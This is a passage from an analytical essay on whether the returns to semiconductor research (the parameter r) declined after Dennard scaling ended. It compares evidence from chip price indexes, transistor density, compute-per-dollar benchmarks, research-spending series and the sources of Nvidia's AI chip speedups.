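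Coyle and Hampton (2023) provide the best evidence against a drop in 2005. In *Progress of computing*, they estimate the cost of computation, taking account of new types of chip and of cloud computing, in which customers rent computers by the hour. They find that the cost kept falling rapidly along its long-run trend until the mid-2010s, when the decline slowed. Since growth in research effort had already slowed by then, a steady fall in cost would mean that r held up, or even rose, during the decade after Dennard scaling ended. Cloud prices also reflect competition and the efficiency of data centres, so not all of the decline in cost is a return on chip research. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a large drop in 2005 and fits a fall that began about ten years later.

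### What graphics processors suggest

Defenders of a value near five can reply that the largest falls come from chips less suited to AI than graphics processors, which perform the many simple parallel calculations that AI requires. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson cites Epoch AI's estimate that FLOP/$ doubles every 2.5 years, which matches the 28% growth in the table for graphics processors. The r of 5.2 for graphics processors is 27% below the value for 1970–2008, while the r for the general series is 40% below it. Given how uncertain the 2008 reading is, the general series could easily have an r of 5.2 too.

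The reply weakens the case for a steep fall but doesn't show that r was constant. The graphics processor data begin in 2006, so they can't be compared with an earlier value for the same kind of chip. Someone who starts from Davidson's 7.1 still has to explain a fall in r.

The estimate of effort growth may also be too low. Davidson divides progress in graphics processors by the growth of research across the whole semiconductor industry, although effort devoted to these chips grew faster. Research spending at Nvidia, their leading designer, rose by 14% a year between 2005 and 2021. Dividing 28% by 14% gives an r of only 2. This understates r because Nvidia's chips also benefited from research by their manufacturers and by makers of manufacturing equipment, whose budgets grew more slowly. The right value is probably between 2 and 5.2, depending on how much of the improvement came from design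 and how much from manufacturing.

Richard Jones accepts part of the reply in a later post, *Moore's Law, past and future*. He still sees a slowdown in the growth of raw computing power, but says specialised designs such as graphics processors have made up for some of it. Much of the improvement in Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, came from more efficient ways of representing numbers and doing arithmetic with them. Jones wonders whether such gains will also run into diminishing returns. A number needs at least one bit, so a designer who has gone from 32 bits to 8 can halve the length only three more times.

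## How the choice of data changes the answer

The choice of progress measure alone can determine whether r appears to rise or fall. Davidson estimates that cumulative effort grew by 8.5% a year until 2008 and by 5.4% a year afterwards. If progress is measured in FLOP/$, r falls from about 7 to about 4. With the steady 35% growth in transistor counts that Bloom and colleagues assumed, r rises from 4.1 (35/8.5) to 6.5 (35/5.4).

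For r to have stayed at 4.1, growth in transistor counts must have slowed to 4.1 × 5.4%, or about 22% a year. If it slowed less than that, r for density rose; if it slowed more, r fell. (Growth rates of progress and effort are again continuously compounded, while falls in prices are ordinary yearly percentages.)

### Transistor density from 2005 to about 2018

The 35% annual growth rate that Bloom and colleagues used is for transistors per chip. Chips also became larger, so the number of transistors per unit of area grew more slowly. In *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) put the area of a chip component in 2014 at about 1/400,000 of its area in 1969, which implies that the number of components per unit of area grew 29% a year.

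Density grew faster after 1994 than before. A new process node normally makes the smallest features 30% shorter, which halves the area of a component. Byrne and colleagues find that Intel took an average of 2.9 years per node from 1971 to 1994 and 1.9 years from 1994 to 2014, and that the pace was no slower in the decade after 2004 than in the decade before. The implied growth in density is 25% a year until 1994 and 38% afterwards. Flamm (2018), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, attributes the faster pace to the industry's decision to coordinate the many technologies that a new node requires, first through the American research consortium SEMATECH and later worldwide. But some of Intel's acceleration was catching up with the makers of memory chips. Flamm estimates that Intel was three years behind them in 1991 and had caught up by 1997.

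Feature size also overstates the density of real chips, because the wiring between transistors takes up more and more room. Intel has published the average area per transistor at each node, and Flamm read the values off its chart. This area fell by 38% per node between 2004 and 2012, instead of the expected 50%, and then by about half at the 14-nanometre node in 2014. Density therefore rose about 14-fold in ten years, or 27% a year.

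After that the two-year cycle broke down. In early 2018 Intel expected to launch its next node no earlier than the end of that year. Density grew by 19% a year from 2004 to 2018 if the period ends just before that launch, and by 24% if it ends just after a launch at the end of 2018, assuming that the new node doubled density. These rates fall on either side of the break-even rate of 22% and give an r for density of 3.5 to 4.4 after 2004, compared with 4.1 before. Measuring density per unit of area in the earlier period too gives growth of about 29% a year from 1971 to 2004 and an earlier r of 3.4, which suggests that r held steady or rose slightly.

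Intel's figures are imperfect evidence. Flamm finds it puzzling that the area fell by exactly 38% at five nodes in a row, and suspects that Intel reported a long-run trend rather than measurements. Intel was also losing its lead. By early 2017 TSMC was producing a node that many in the industry considered half a step ahead of Intel's, so the best density available grew somewhat faster than Intel's own. Neither problem is evidence that r fell, and the density record up to about 2018 is compatible with a constant r.

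### The dispute over chip prices

Greater transistor density matters to a buyer only if it makes computation cheaper, and official statistics suggest that it nearly stopped doing so after 2011. Flamm reports that the US producer price index for microprocessors fell by almost 50% a year around 2000, by 11% a year from 2007 to 2011, and by only 3% a year from 2011 to early 2015.

Byrne and colleagues argue that the index stopped working. It follows the price of each chip model over time and averages the changes. Suppose Intel launches a chip each year that is 40% faster than the last, always charges $300, and never cuts the price of older models. The index stays flat, although a dollar buys 40% more performance every year. The method worked well in 2000 and 2001, when Intel cut the list price of every new desktop model within a year of its launch. Intel did so for about 60% of the models launched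 between 2004 and 2009, and for about 20% of later ones.

Their alternative is a hedonic index, which uses a regression to separate changes in price from changes in quality. They measure quality by how fast a chip runs standard programs. They use only prices from early in a model's life, since large customers may later pay much less than the list price. On this index, prices fell by 42% a year between 2009 and 2013, compared with 6% in the official index.

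Flamm disputes both choices. If list prices had stopped tracking actual prices after 2006, their relation to retail prices should have changed too. Flamm tested this with 1,580 monthly observations of 163 Intel models sold by online retailers between 2000 and 2010, and found no change. The test cannot rule out discounts for large computer makers, whose contract prices are not public, but it makes a sudden break between list and actual prices less likely.

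The choice of quality measure matters more. Flamm's hedonic index, which controls for technical features such as clock speed, on-chip memory and power consumption, fell by 37% a year from 2006 to 2009 but by only 3% a year from late 2010 to 2014. When Byrne and colleagues used technical features instead of measured performance, they also found a sharp slowdown after 2004. They argue that clock speeds had stalled and that a regression on clock speed misses the other ways Intel improved performance. Flamm answers that a small set of chip features explains 99% of the variation in benchmark scores, and that these features belong in the regression because they also affect production costs.

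Measured performance is the better choice for estimating r, because the aim is to measure how much computation a dollar buys. But 42% looks high. Byrne and colleagues also report that the average launch price fell by 11% a year from 2000 to 2013, and that performance on parallel work rose by 29% a year from 2004 to 2013. Together, these rates imply that the price of a given amount of performance fell by about 31% a year. The official index clearly missed a large decline, though probably a smaller one than Byrne and colleagues' preferred index shows.

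Memory chip prices also began to fall more slowly. In the indexes Flamm collected from the Korean and Japanese central banks, they fell 27–38% a year between 2005 and 2011, but at most 14% a year over the next five years. Some of the slowdown may reflect weaker competition, since by 2011 three companies sold 80–90% of the main type of computer memory. Intel set out to raise its profit margins around 2010, when its rival AMD had become much weaker. Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel warn against treating movements in chip prices or costs as changes in the pace of technology, even over moderately long periods.

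Using production costs would avoid the problem of profit margins, but Intel has published two incompatible histories of its costs. According to a slide it showed investors in 2012, its cost per transistor fell 8.9-fold between early 2004 and mid-2012. According to a 2015 slide, it fell only 3.8-fold over the same period. Flamm thinks one important reason for the difference is that Intel switched from counting transistors on real chips to using a theoretical measure of area.

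The cost per transistor also depends on how many chips a company makes. A set of masks, which carry a chip's pattern, cost less than $1 million at the 130-nanometre node and $10–18 million at 14 nanometres. Intel could spread this cost over hundreds of millions of processors, but companies with smaller orders could not. From about 2012, several of them complained that their cost per transistor had stopped falling or had risen. So r for cost can differ between two companies that use the same manufacturing technology.

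### The cost of computing

Dividing a chip's performance by its price avoids the official indexes. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) does this for general-purpose processors sold between 2000 and 2022. It uses the standard SPEC benchmarks, which include speed scores for how quickly a computer finishes one task and rate scores for how many tasks it completes in a given time.

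The published rates are in base-10 logarithms, so a listed decline of 9.0% a year means that a dollar buys about 23% more computation each year. The table gives the rates as continuously compounded growth, averaged across the integer and floating-point benchmarks.

| Growth in computation per dollar | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many tasks at once (rate) | 59% | 25% | 11% |
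| One task at a time (speed) | 31% | 17% | –4% |

In Coyle and Hampton's regressions for general-purpose processors, growth more than halved after 2005 on the rate benchmarks, and the slowdown is statistically significant on three of the four benchmarks. These results don't support their conclusion that the fall in costs slowed only from the mid-2010s, which would count against a drop in r around 2005. Throughput, without adjusting for price, kept improving at its old pace until about 2015. The study is therefore weaker evidence for stable returns after Dennard scaling than its summary suggests.

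Coyle and Hampton's rate benchmarks also support Davidson's estimates, which rest on three readings from a chart. Davidson has FLOP/$ growing by 61% a year before 2005 and 23% a year afterwards, while the benchmarks give 59% and 25%. Combined with Davidson's rates of effort growth, the benchmark figures imply an r of 7.0 before 2005 and 4.6 afterwards. The early period covers only five years, so the close match is partly luck, but the two sets of data are independent.

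The years after 2015 are harder to interpret. The negative figure for single tasks comes entirely from the floating-point benchmark, on which computation became more expensive, perhaps partly because of pandemic shortages and demand for AI. When Coyle and Hampton add graphics processors to the index, growth after 2015 ranges from 4% to 19% a year, depending on how quickly they assume users adopted these chips. With weights taken from a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, it is 14%. If effort kept growing at 5.4%, r would be between 0.8 and 3.5 at these rates.

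The slowdown is clear over a longer period. In a series by the economist William Nordhaus, the cost of computation fell 10,000-fold between 1990 and 2010, or about 46% a year. Coyle and Hampton find that it fell roughly 100-fold between 2000 and 2022, or 21% a year. Nordhaus priced whole computers rather than processors, so the two series are not strictly comparable.

### Which measure matters for running AI

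The table below divides each measure of progress by the same 5.4% growth in cumulative effort.

| Measure of progress | Period | Yearly growth | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official price index for microprocessors | 2009–2013 | 6% | 1.1 |
| Cost per transistor, Intel's 2015 version | 2004–2012 | 16% | 3.0 |
| Transistor density, from Intel's figures | 2004–2018 | 19–24% | 3.5–4.4 |
| Throughput per dollar, Coyle and Hampton | 2005–2015 | 25% | 4.6 |
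| Cost per transistor, Intel's 2012 version | 2004–2012 | 27% | 4.9 |
| Density implied by Intel's smallest features | 2004–2014 | 38% | 7.0 |
| Price index by Byrne and colleagues | 2009–2013 | 54% | 10.1 |

Since AI computations run in parallel, throughput per dollar is the most relevant row. Density matters only through its effect on throughput, and heat can limit that effect. Flamm cites a projection that by 2018 a chip might have to keep up to half of its processors switched off at any time. The best measure would be throughput per dollar on the chips that AI companies buy. The closest available is Davidson's estimate for graphics processors, an r of 5.2.

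Comparing transistor density with FLOP/$ also suggests that researchers could still shrink transistors about as productively as before, but each doubling of density added less computation per dollar. Until 2008, FLOP/$ doubled at least 1.7 times for each doubling of density. Since about 2005 it has doubled roughly once. Under Dennard scaling, faster transistors turned each doubling of density into about 1.5 doublings of computing capacity, but much of that extra speed has gone. Processing silicon has also become more expensive. By 2014 Intel was paying about 2.5 times as much per unit of area as in 2002, partly because the industry never adopted the larger wafers it had expected to reduce costs. The stable record of density is therefore a poor reason to expect a stable r for FLOP/$.

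### From spending to research effort

Companies report their research spending in dollars, so any measure of research effort has to adjust for rising wages or prices. Bloom and colleagues divide by graduates' wages, while Davidson adjusts for general inflation. If wages rise faster than prices, Davidson's method counts the difference as extra research. If graduates' real wages grew by 1% a year, for example, dividing by wages would reduce Davidson's figure for growth in effort from 8.5% to about 7.5% before 2008, and from 5.4% to about 4.4% afterwards. Davidson's values of r would then be 8.1 before 2008 and 5.2 afterwards, instead of 7.1 and 4.3, but r would still fall by more than a third between the two periods.

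Wages are the better deflator for forecasting what additional researchers would achieve, but they suit equipment spending less well. Erdil and colleagues add that the conversion can fail when a field is already spending heavily. Doubling the budget may not buy twice the research, because the extra money can raise prices and the last researcher hired may be less productive than the average one.

The list of firms should match the measure of progress. For density, it should include companies that manufacture chips and their equipment suppliers. For FLOP/$, it should also include companies that only design chips, which Flamm says had a quarter of world chip sales in 2015. These companies send their designs to foundries, which make chips for other companies and had about a third of the world's capacity. The list should also change over time. AMD and IBM, for example, have stopped manufacturing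 chips, so little of their current research is likely to make transistors smaller. A series that keeps counting their whole budgets overstates the effort devoted to density and underestimates r.

A narrow list also tends to give a low r, as the counts for Intel or Nvidia alone did. Erdil and colleagues point out that because effort in a new field starts from almost nothing, it can grow much faster than effort in the broader field around it.

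Any plausible list of research will miss some of it. Bloom and colleagues gave up on a case study of the price of light because the relevant research ranged from electric generators to LEDs, and they couldn't assemble a matching series of research effort. Chips have a milder version of this problem. Flamm notes that cheaper computers also made it cheaper to design and manufacture the next generation of chips. Counts of researchers leave out this computing power. If its use grew faster than the number of researchers, some of the progress credited to researchers came from their computers, and r for researchers alone is lower than the estimates suggest.

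### Research done before the series begins

When λ is 1, A^β is proportional to all the research done so far. If R₁ and R₂ are the totals up to two dates, including everything before the data begin, then

r = ln(A₂/A₁) / ln(R₂/R₁)

This holds exactly as long as the starting stock R₁ is right, no matter how unevenly effort grew. An error in R₁ can make r appear to change when it didn't. The next table uses the figures of Bloom and colleagues, with yearly effort growing smoothly 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 and transistor counts growing by a steady 35% a year. The rows differ only in the assumed amount of research before 1971.

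| Research before 1971, in years of effort at the 1971 level | r, 1971–2004 | r, 2004–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 15 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 24 | 6.4 | 5.5 |

If effort had grown by 15% a year before 1971, the accumulated stock would equal 7 years of research at the 1971 level. A stock of 24 years would require research at that level ever since the invention of the transistor in 1947, so it is close to an upper limit. Depending on which starting stock in this range is assumed, r can rise, stay constant or fall, even with the same data after 1971.

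The later estimate varies much less than the earlier one, because by 2004 the research done before 1971 was a small part of the total. This error therefore probably has little effect on estimates of r for recent decades, but it could still affect claims about how r has changed. If Davidson's series leaves out some early research, r before 2008 was higher than 7.1 and has fallen further than the estimates show.

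The simple ratio of yearly growth rates needs no starting stock, but it equals r only when effort has long been growing steadily, which isn't true of recent decades. Davidson puts growth in yearly research spending at about 4% for 2000–2020. Dividing the 23% growth in FLOP/$ by 4% gives an r of 5.8, and the 28% growth for graphics processors gives 7. Both values are too high and would suggest that r had hardly fallen. Cumulative effort was still growing by 5.4% a year because yearly effort had grown faster in earlier decades. If yearly effort continued to grow by 4%, growth in cumulative effort would gradually fall to 4%. FLOP/$ growth would then slow from 23% to about 17% a year with r constant at 4.3.

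If λ is below 1, the formula sums each year's effort after raising it to the power λ, so the answer depends on λ, which nobody has measured well for chips. Erdil and colleagues show that estimating both exponents requires the level of technology on at least four dates. Davidson's general series for FLOP/$ has three, so it can give r only for an assumed λ. Erdil and colleagues also find that the simple ratio of growth rates can differ from more careful estimates by a factor of three or more in realistic cases.

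### Spending since 2015

The spending series that Davidson used stops in 2015, before most of the boom in AI chips. Estimates for later years therefore depend on the assumed growth of research since then. The following table shows how much this assumption matters if FLOP/$ kept growing by 23% a year from 2018 to 2026. It assumes that research in 2018 added 5% to the cumulative total, which is about what Davidson's growth rates imply.

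| Growth in yearly effort, 2018–2026 | Growth in cumulative effort | r | Simple ratio of yearly growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4.9% | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| 10% | 6.0% | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| 15% | 7.2% | 3.2 | 1.5 |

Growth of 15% across the whole industry would be more than twice the average for 1971–2014, but it would reduce r only to about 3, because eight years of rapid growth add less to the total than the decades before them. The simple ratio would fall to 1.5, wrongly suggesting that returns had collapsed. A boom also raises measured effort before its results reach the market, so r is likely to look too low while spending is accelerating. Faster spending since 2015 could lower the estimate of r below 4, but is unlikely on its own to bring it close to 1.

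### The ability of the average researcher

Counting researchers means treating those of 1970 and 2020 as equally able. Ekerdt and Wu (2024) argue in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* that they were not. The share of American workers employed in research has tripled since the 1960s. If the people best suited to research were already doing it, the field could expand only by hiring people less suited to it, and average ability would fall.

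Ekerdt and Wu infer ability from earnings. Researchers who leave for other work earn less than those who stay, while people who move into research earn more than the graduates who remain in other work. This suggests that the researchers closest to leaving are less able than the average researcher. Earnings have also become more unequal since 1960 among both researchers and other graduates, as one would expect if both groups had come to include a wider range of ability. Ekerdt and Wu estimate that the average ability of researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017, mainly because many more people went to college. In an updated appendix (2026), they estimate a fall of 52.6% between 1960 and 2021.

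Patent data suggest the same conclusion. Inventors whose first patent came in the 2010s received about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the patent. Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge that part of the gap could reflect experience, particularly if newcomers now have to learn more before they can contribute.

A fall of 52.6% over 61 years is about 1.2% a year. If it applied equally to chip research, effective effort grew 1.2 percentage points a year more slowly than in the headline figures. The estimate from Bloom and colleagues would rise from 5.2 to 6.4. Dividing by graduates' wages does not already correct for this, because the average graduate's ability also fell, which held back the average wage.

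The estimate covers the whole American economy, though, while chip research is spread over several countries and its leading companies may be able to hire more selectively. It also overstates the fall in ability if pay became more unequal for reasons unrelated to ability. Even the full correction removes little of the decline in r for FLOP/$. Subtracting 1.2 points from effort growth in both of Davidson's periods gives an r of 8.4 before 2008 and 5.5 afterwards.

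## Multicore processors and specialised chips

Multicore processors and specialised chips greatly raised performance after clock speeds stalled, but they support a stable r only if designers can keep finding similar gains. Most of the improvement in AI chips since 2012 came from changes that have a limit, and at least one of these changes has almost reached it. Excluding such changes, recent progress in AI chips implies an r of about 4.

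### Why designers added processors

A processor's power consumption is proportional to its clock speed and to the square of its voltage. A slower clock allows a lower voltage, so power falls faster than speed. Two processors running at 80% of the original clock speed and voltage use about 1.02 times the power of one processor at full speed (2 × 0.8³), and together they can do 1.6 times as much work.

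Extra transistors can add more performance as a second processor than as part of a single larger one. Zhang (2022), in *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!*, cites a rule of thumb that a processor's performance grows as the square root of its number of transistors, so doubling them adds 41%. Before 2000, each generation also raised clock speed by about 40%, which together with the extra transistors roughly doubled performance. Once clock speeds stalled, doubling the size of a processor added only 41%, while adding a second processor offered up to 100%.

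The second processor helps only if a program can divide its work. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that the part of a program that must run in order limits the total gain. If a share p of the work can run in parallel on n processors, the speedup is

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

If a program takes 100 seconds on one processor and 90 seconds of that work can be split evenly among several, two processors finish it in 10 + 45 = 55 seconds, which is 1.8 times as fast. Sixteen processors finish it in 15.6 seconds, or 6.4 times as fast. The remaining 10 seconds of work can't be split, so adding processors can make the program at most ten times as fast.

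Under Amdahl's law, r for a program's speed falls as processors are added, even if r for density is constant. Suppose r for density is 4 and each doubling of density doubles the number of processors on a chip. Going from one processor to two speeds up the example program by 82%, which gives an r of 3.4 for its speed. Going from 8 to 16 speeds it up by 36%, which gives an r of 1.8, and going from 64 to 128 speeds it up by less than 7%, which gives an r of 0.4.

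AI has largely avoided this limit so far because the matrices it multiplies have grown along with the chips. A program that is 99.99% parallel can run up to 10,000 times faster. For ordinary programs of a fixed size, though, the gains from multicore designs ran out within about a decade.

### Why part of a chip stays idle

Power limits a chip's performance even when its program is perfectly parallel. At a fixed voltage, each generation of chips uses about 1.4 times as much power as the last for the same chip area, even if the transistors switch no faster. To stay within the original power limit, a designer can keep only about 70% of the transistors active at once after one generation, and only about a quarter after four. Engineers call the idle part of the chip dark silicon.

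Each doubling of density therefore adds only half a doubling of computing capacity, compared with one and a half doublings under Dennard scaling. Real chips have done somewhat better, because manufacturers raised power limits and continued to reduce voltage slightly. But power severely constrains large chips. Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019) estimated in *The Accelerator Wall* that an 800-watt limit would reduce the potential throughput of an 800-square-millimetre chip at the 5-nanometre node by about 70%.

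FLOP/$ has doubled roughly once per doubling of density since 2005, so about half of that progress must have come from something other than shrinking. Specialised circuits supplied much of that half by doing more arithmetic with the same energy. An ordinary processor uses very little of its energy for arithmetic. In a 2023 lecture, *Hardware for Deep Learning*, Nvidia's chief scientist Bill Dally said that one instruction on a common ARM processor takes 250 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while adding two 16-bit numbers takes 0.032. The processor uses the rest to fetch and decode the instruction, predict which one comes next, and move data.

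A circuit that performs only one kind of calculation avoids most of this overhead. Because dark silicon means that part of a chip has to be off at any moment, designers also lose little by filling that part with circuits that run only for certain tasks.

### Where the gains of AI chips came from

Dally has twice broken down Nvidia's progress into the gains from each source, which multiply together. The 2023 lecture covers a 1,000-fold rise over ten years in the speed at which a single chip runs AI models. A later talk, in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), covers a 5,000-fold rise over twelve years.

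| Source of the gain | Over 10 years | Over 12 years | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers | 16× | 32× | Two halvings, from 4 bits to 1 |
| Matrix units and other complex instructions | 12.5× | about 13× | About 11% |
| Smaller transistors | 2.5× | 3× | Depends on manufacturing |
| Skipping zeros (sparsity) | 2× | 2× | Depends on how many zeros models tolerate |
| Two pieces of silicon sold as one chip | – | 2× | Little per dollar |

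Dividing the 5,000 by the other gains leaves the figure of 13. Smaller transistors supplied 1.6 of the 12.3 doublings, or 13%. This probably understates their share, because Dally counts only the improvement in performance per watt, and smaller transistors also made room for the matrix units.

Shorter numbers contributed most. In 2012 Nvidia's chips used 32-bit numbers for AI arithmetic, and the newest chips in the comparison use 4-bit numbers. A multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so halving the length of both cuts the energy of a multiplication to about a quarter. The two remaining halvings, from 4 bits to 1, would yield at most a 16-fold gain, or four doublings, about four years of progress at Nvidia's recent pace.

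It is less certain how short numbers can become before models lose too much accuracy. The Next Platform, a trade publication, reported in the era of Nvidia's Turing chips (first released in 2018) that Dally did not expect numbers to become much shorter than four bits, but by 2026 he did. In the meantime, Nvidia had learned to get nearly six-bit accuracy from four-bit numbers. Its method cuts off rare extreme values and gives each group of 16 numbers its own scale factor. Storing the scale factors brings the true length to 4.5 bits per number.

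Dally also disputes that one bit is the limit, because a technique called arithmetic coding can store predictable symbols in less than one bit each. This reduces memory use and data movement, but the one-bit limit still applies to arithmetic because the multiplier has to work on decoded numbers.

Chip designers have little left to gain from more complex instructions. A graphics processor uses about 30 picojoules to fetch and decode an instruction to multiply and add, along with its data, and 1.5 to do the arithmetic. In 2017 Nvidia introduced an instruction that multiplies two small matrices, so that one fetch covers 128 operations. By Dally's figures, this reduced the energy per operation from about 16 picojoules to 1.1. On current chips, fetching and decoding use about 11% as much energy as the arithmetic, so eliminating this overhead would improve efficiency by only about 11%.

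With sparsity, a chip doubles its speed by skipping two of every four numbers in a matrix when they are zero. This works only if a model's developers have set at least half of these numbers to zero without making the model less accurate. Sparser patterns could increase the speed further, but they require models with even more zeros.

Joining two pieces of silicon in one package makes a chip faster but does not make computation much cheaper, because the manufacturer must produce twice as much silicon. Dally called this cheating "a little bit" and put the real gain for one GPU closer to 2,500-fold.

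If designers reached one-bit numbers, eliminated the instruction overhead and got one more doubling from sparsity, these three sources would add about five doublings, compared with nearly ten since 2012. Dally concedes that the easy gains are gone but sees room for "a bunch of doublings". Merritt, in *Heeding Huang's Law*, an article on Nvidia's website, adds better memory and communication circuits to Dally's list of opportunities. These circuits leave more room to save energy, since reading one 32-bit number from memory outside the chip takes about 170 times as much energy as multiplying it.

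### The limits of specialisation

Fuchs and Wentzlaff estimated how much of the improvement in specialised chips came from better design. They used the data sheets of 1,612 general-purpose processors and 1,001 graphics processors to build a model that predicts a chip's potential from its size, process node, clock speed and power limit. They then divided the actual improvement of specialised chips by the improvement the model predicts. A quotient of 1 means that a chip improved only because its transistors did.

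| Task | Total improvement in speed | Improvement beyond transistors |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining on dedicated chips (per unit of area) | 510× | 1.7× |
| Video decoding on dedicated chips | 64× | Below 1 for the fastest chips |
| Five video game tests on graphics processors | 4–6× | 0.95–1.44× |
| Image recognition on reprogrammable chips | 9–24× | Up to 6× |

Bitcoin mining is the clearest example of specialisation giving a large gain only once. Miners compute the same function repeatedly. Moving from an ordinary processor to the first dedicated chips raised performance per unit of area about 1,000-fold. After that, nearly all progress came from smaller transistors, because there are few ways to lay out a fixed calculation in hardware. *Computer Architecture Today*, a blog on processor design, adds that parallelism is not a lasting substitute, because dark silicon will limit it too.

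Image recognition with neural networks was the exception. Fuchs and Wentzlaff attributed this to the field being new, with researchers still finding better algorithms for the same chips. They expected these gains to level off as the field matured, as the gains in video and games had.

This pattern also explains much of the difference between Fuchs and Wentzlaff's results and Dally's. Both studied graphics processors over partly the same years, but Fuchs and Wentzlaff looked at games, which gained almost nothing beyond better transistors, while Dally looked at AI, which gained mostly from design. Graphics processors had been designed for games from the start, whereas those of 2012 were not designed for AI at all. Fuchs and Wentzlaff also credit every additional transistor to manufacturing, so their model would count some of what Dally calls design as physical progress.

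They also projected that if transistors stopped shrinking at 5 nanometres, which was then the expected limit, speed would rise by a further factor of 1.4 to 2.5 for graphics and 2.1 to 3.4 for neural networks on reprogrammable chips. The ranges depend on whether speed keeps rising in proportion to a chip's physical potential or only with its logarithm.

AI chips have since gone well beyond these figures. Dally's slides put Nvidia's 2017 V100 at 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second and its 2022 H100 at about 1,000 trillion. This eightfold gain in five years did not depend on shorter numbers or sparsity. It doesn't refute the projection, because the projection concerned other chips and tasks, and Fuchs and Wentzlaff considered it least reliable for neural networks. Manufacturers also kept shrinking transistors beyond 5 nanometres.

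Some of the later progress came from exceeding the limits that Fuchs and Wentzlaff had assumed for graphics processors, which were 815 square millimetres and 345 watts per chip. Nvidia's B300, released in 2025, uses two pieces of silicon, each near the largest printable size, and consumes 1,100 watts. Buyers pay for both the silicon and the electricity, so such a chip raises FLOP/$ by much less than it raises speed.

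### What the graphics processor data show

In 2022 Epoch AI examined 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 and found that FLOP/$ doubled every 2.46 years. Davidson's r of 5.2 is based on this finding. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across 102 chips Nvidia sold for data centres between 2007 and 2025, peak speed doubled every 1.43 years for 16-bit operations and every 1.67 years for 32-bit operations. Memory capacity and bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can read from memory) took about 3.3 to 3.4 years to double.

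The table converts the results to continuously compounded growth and divides each by the 5.4% growth in cumulative research effort used earlier.

| Measure | Yearly growth | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| **Epoch AI, 2006–2021** | | |
| 32-bit operations per dollar, all chips | 28% | 5.2 |
| The same, best chip of each month | 23% | 4.4 |
| The same, chips used in AI research | 33% | 6.2 |
| **Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2007–2025** | | |
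| 16-bit operations per chip, ignoring price | 48% | 9.0 |
| 16-bit operations per dollar | 34% | 6.3 |
| The same, with sparsity | 40% | 7.5 |
| 32-bit operations per dollar | 27% | 5.0 |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar | 7.5% | 1.4 |

If research on AI chips grew faster than research in the whole industry, every value is too high, but the differences between the rows don't change. Del Sozzo and colleagues also use launch prices in current dollars. Adjusting for inflation of about 2.5% a year would raise their per-dollar values by roughly 0.5. The prices are uncertain because large customers negotiate their own deals and about a third of the chips had no usable price.

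Leaving out price inflates r the most. The launch price of Nvidia's fastest chips rose by about 23% a year, so speed per dollar rose much more slowly than speed. Nvidia sells over 90% of data centre graphics processors, and part of the price increase is probably higher profit margin rather than higher cost.

Comparing speeds at different precisions inflates r further. Huang's law, named after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, compares the 16-bit speed of a 2016 chip with the 4-bit speed of a 2024 chip. The resulting 1,000-fold gain in eight years implies an r of 16. Shorter numbers account for a factor of four of that gain, and sparsity for a factor of two. Without these two factors, r is about 11, still with no adjustment for price.

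Even a trend for a single precision can include a change in how speed is measured. Nvidia's chips had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues use 32-bit speeds for the earlier years of their 16-bit series. They also include matrix units from their introduction. They find that 16-bit speed grew by 62% a year, compared with 36% in a later Epoch AI study that kept matrix units separate (both ordinary yearly percentages). Del Sozzo and colleagues argue for a single series because matrix units compete with other circuits for space on the chip. A single series is the right way to measure what buyers got, but it includes the one-time jump from adding matrix units in the growth rate.

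Designers made room for matrix units partly by removing circuits for 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations use but AI rarely needs. Nvidia's B300 has few of these circuits left, so removing more would free little space. Performance at 64 bits has improved much more slowly, and on the newest chips it has fallen.

Comparing the V100 and H100 gives a rough estimate without these steps, since both chips have matrix units and both speeds are measured with 16-bit numbers. Speed per chip grew by 42% a year. If prices rose by about 20% a year (continuously compounded), the trend for Nvidia's fastest chips, operations per dollar grew by about 21% a year. That gives an r of 3.9, or slightly more after adjusting for inflation. This estimate uses only two chips and an average price trend, but it is close to Davidson's 4.3 for all kinds of chips in 2008–2018.

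### Peak speed and memory

All these estimates use peak speed, which few programs reach. Nvidia calculates the peak from a clock speed that a chip can sustain only briefly. Software also changes how much of the peak a program can use. According to Dally, programmers made the H100 two and a half to three times faster on standard AI tests in the six months after its release. Researchers who used measured speeds instead would attribute that gain to the chip unless they held the software constant.

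Memory matters more for AI because a language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read every number in the model from memory for each token. When the chip serves a single user, it spends most of its time waiting for data, so adding arithmetic units does not make it faster. For this work, r is closer to the 1.4 in the table than to 6.3.

Shorter numbers have eased the bandwidth problem. A model stored in 4-bit numbers needs an eighth of the bandwidth of one stored in 32-bit numbers. Spread over 18 years, that adds about 12 percentage points to yearly growth and raises r from 1.4 to about 3.5. Companies can also process many users' requests together, so that one reading of the model serves them all and arithmetic becomes the limit again. But combining requests slows the response to each user, and the gains from shortening numbers end when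 they cannot be shortened further. An estimate of r based on peak operations is therefore too high for an AI system that has to answer one user quickly.

### A chain of one-time gains

Someone who believes in a constant r can reply that chips have always improved through gains that each had a limit. The switch to CMOS circuits could cut power consumption only once, and designers could shorten the clock cycle only so far. An engineer in 1990 could not have listed matrix units or 4-bit numbers among future improvements. Known methods always look nearly used up because nobody can list the ones still to be invented. Dally's changing view of the four-bit limit is a recent example.

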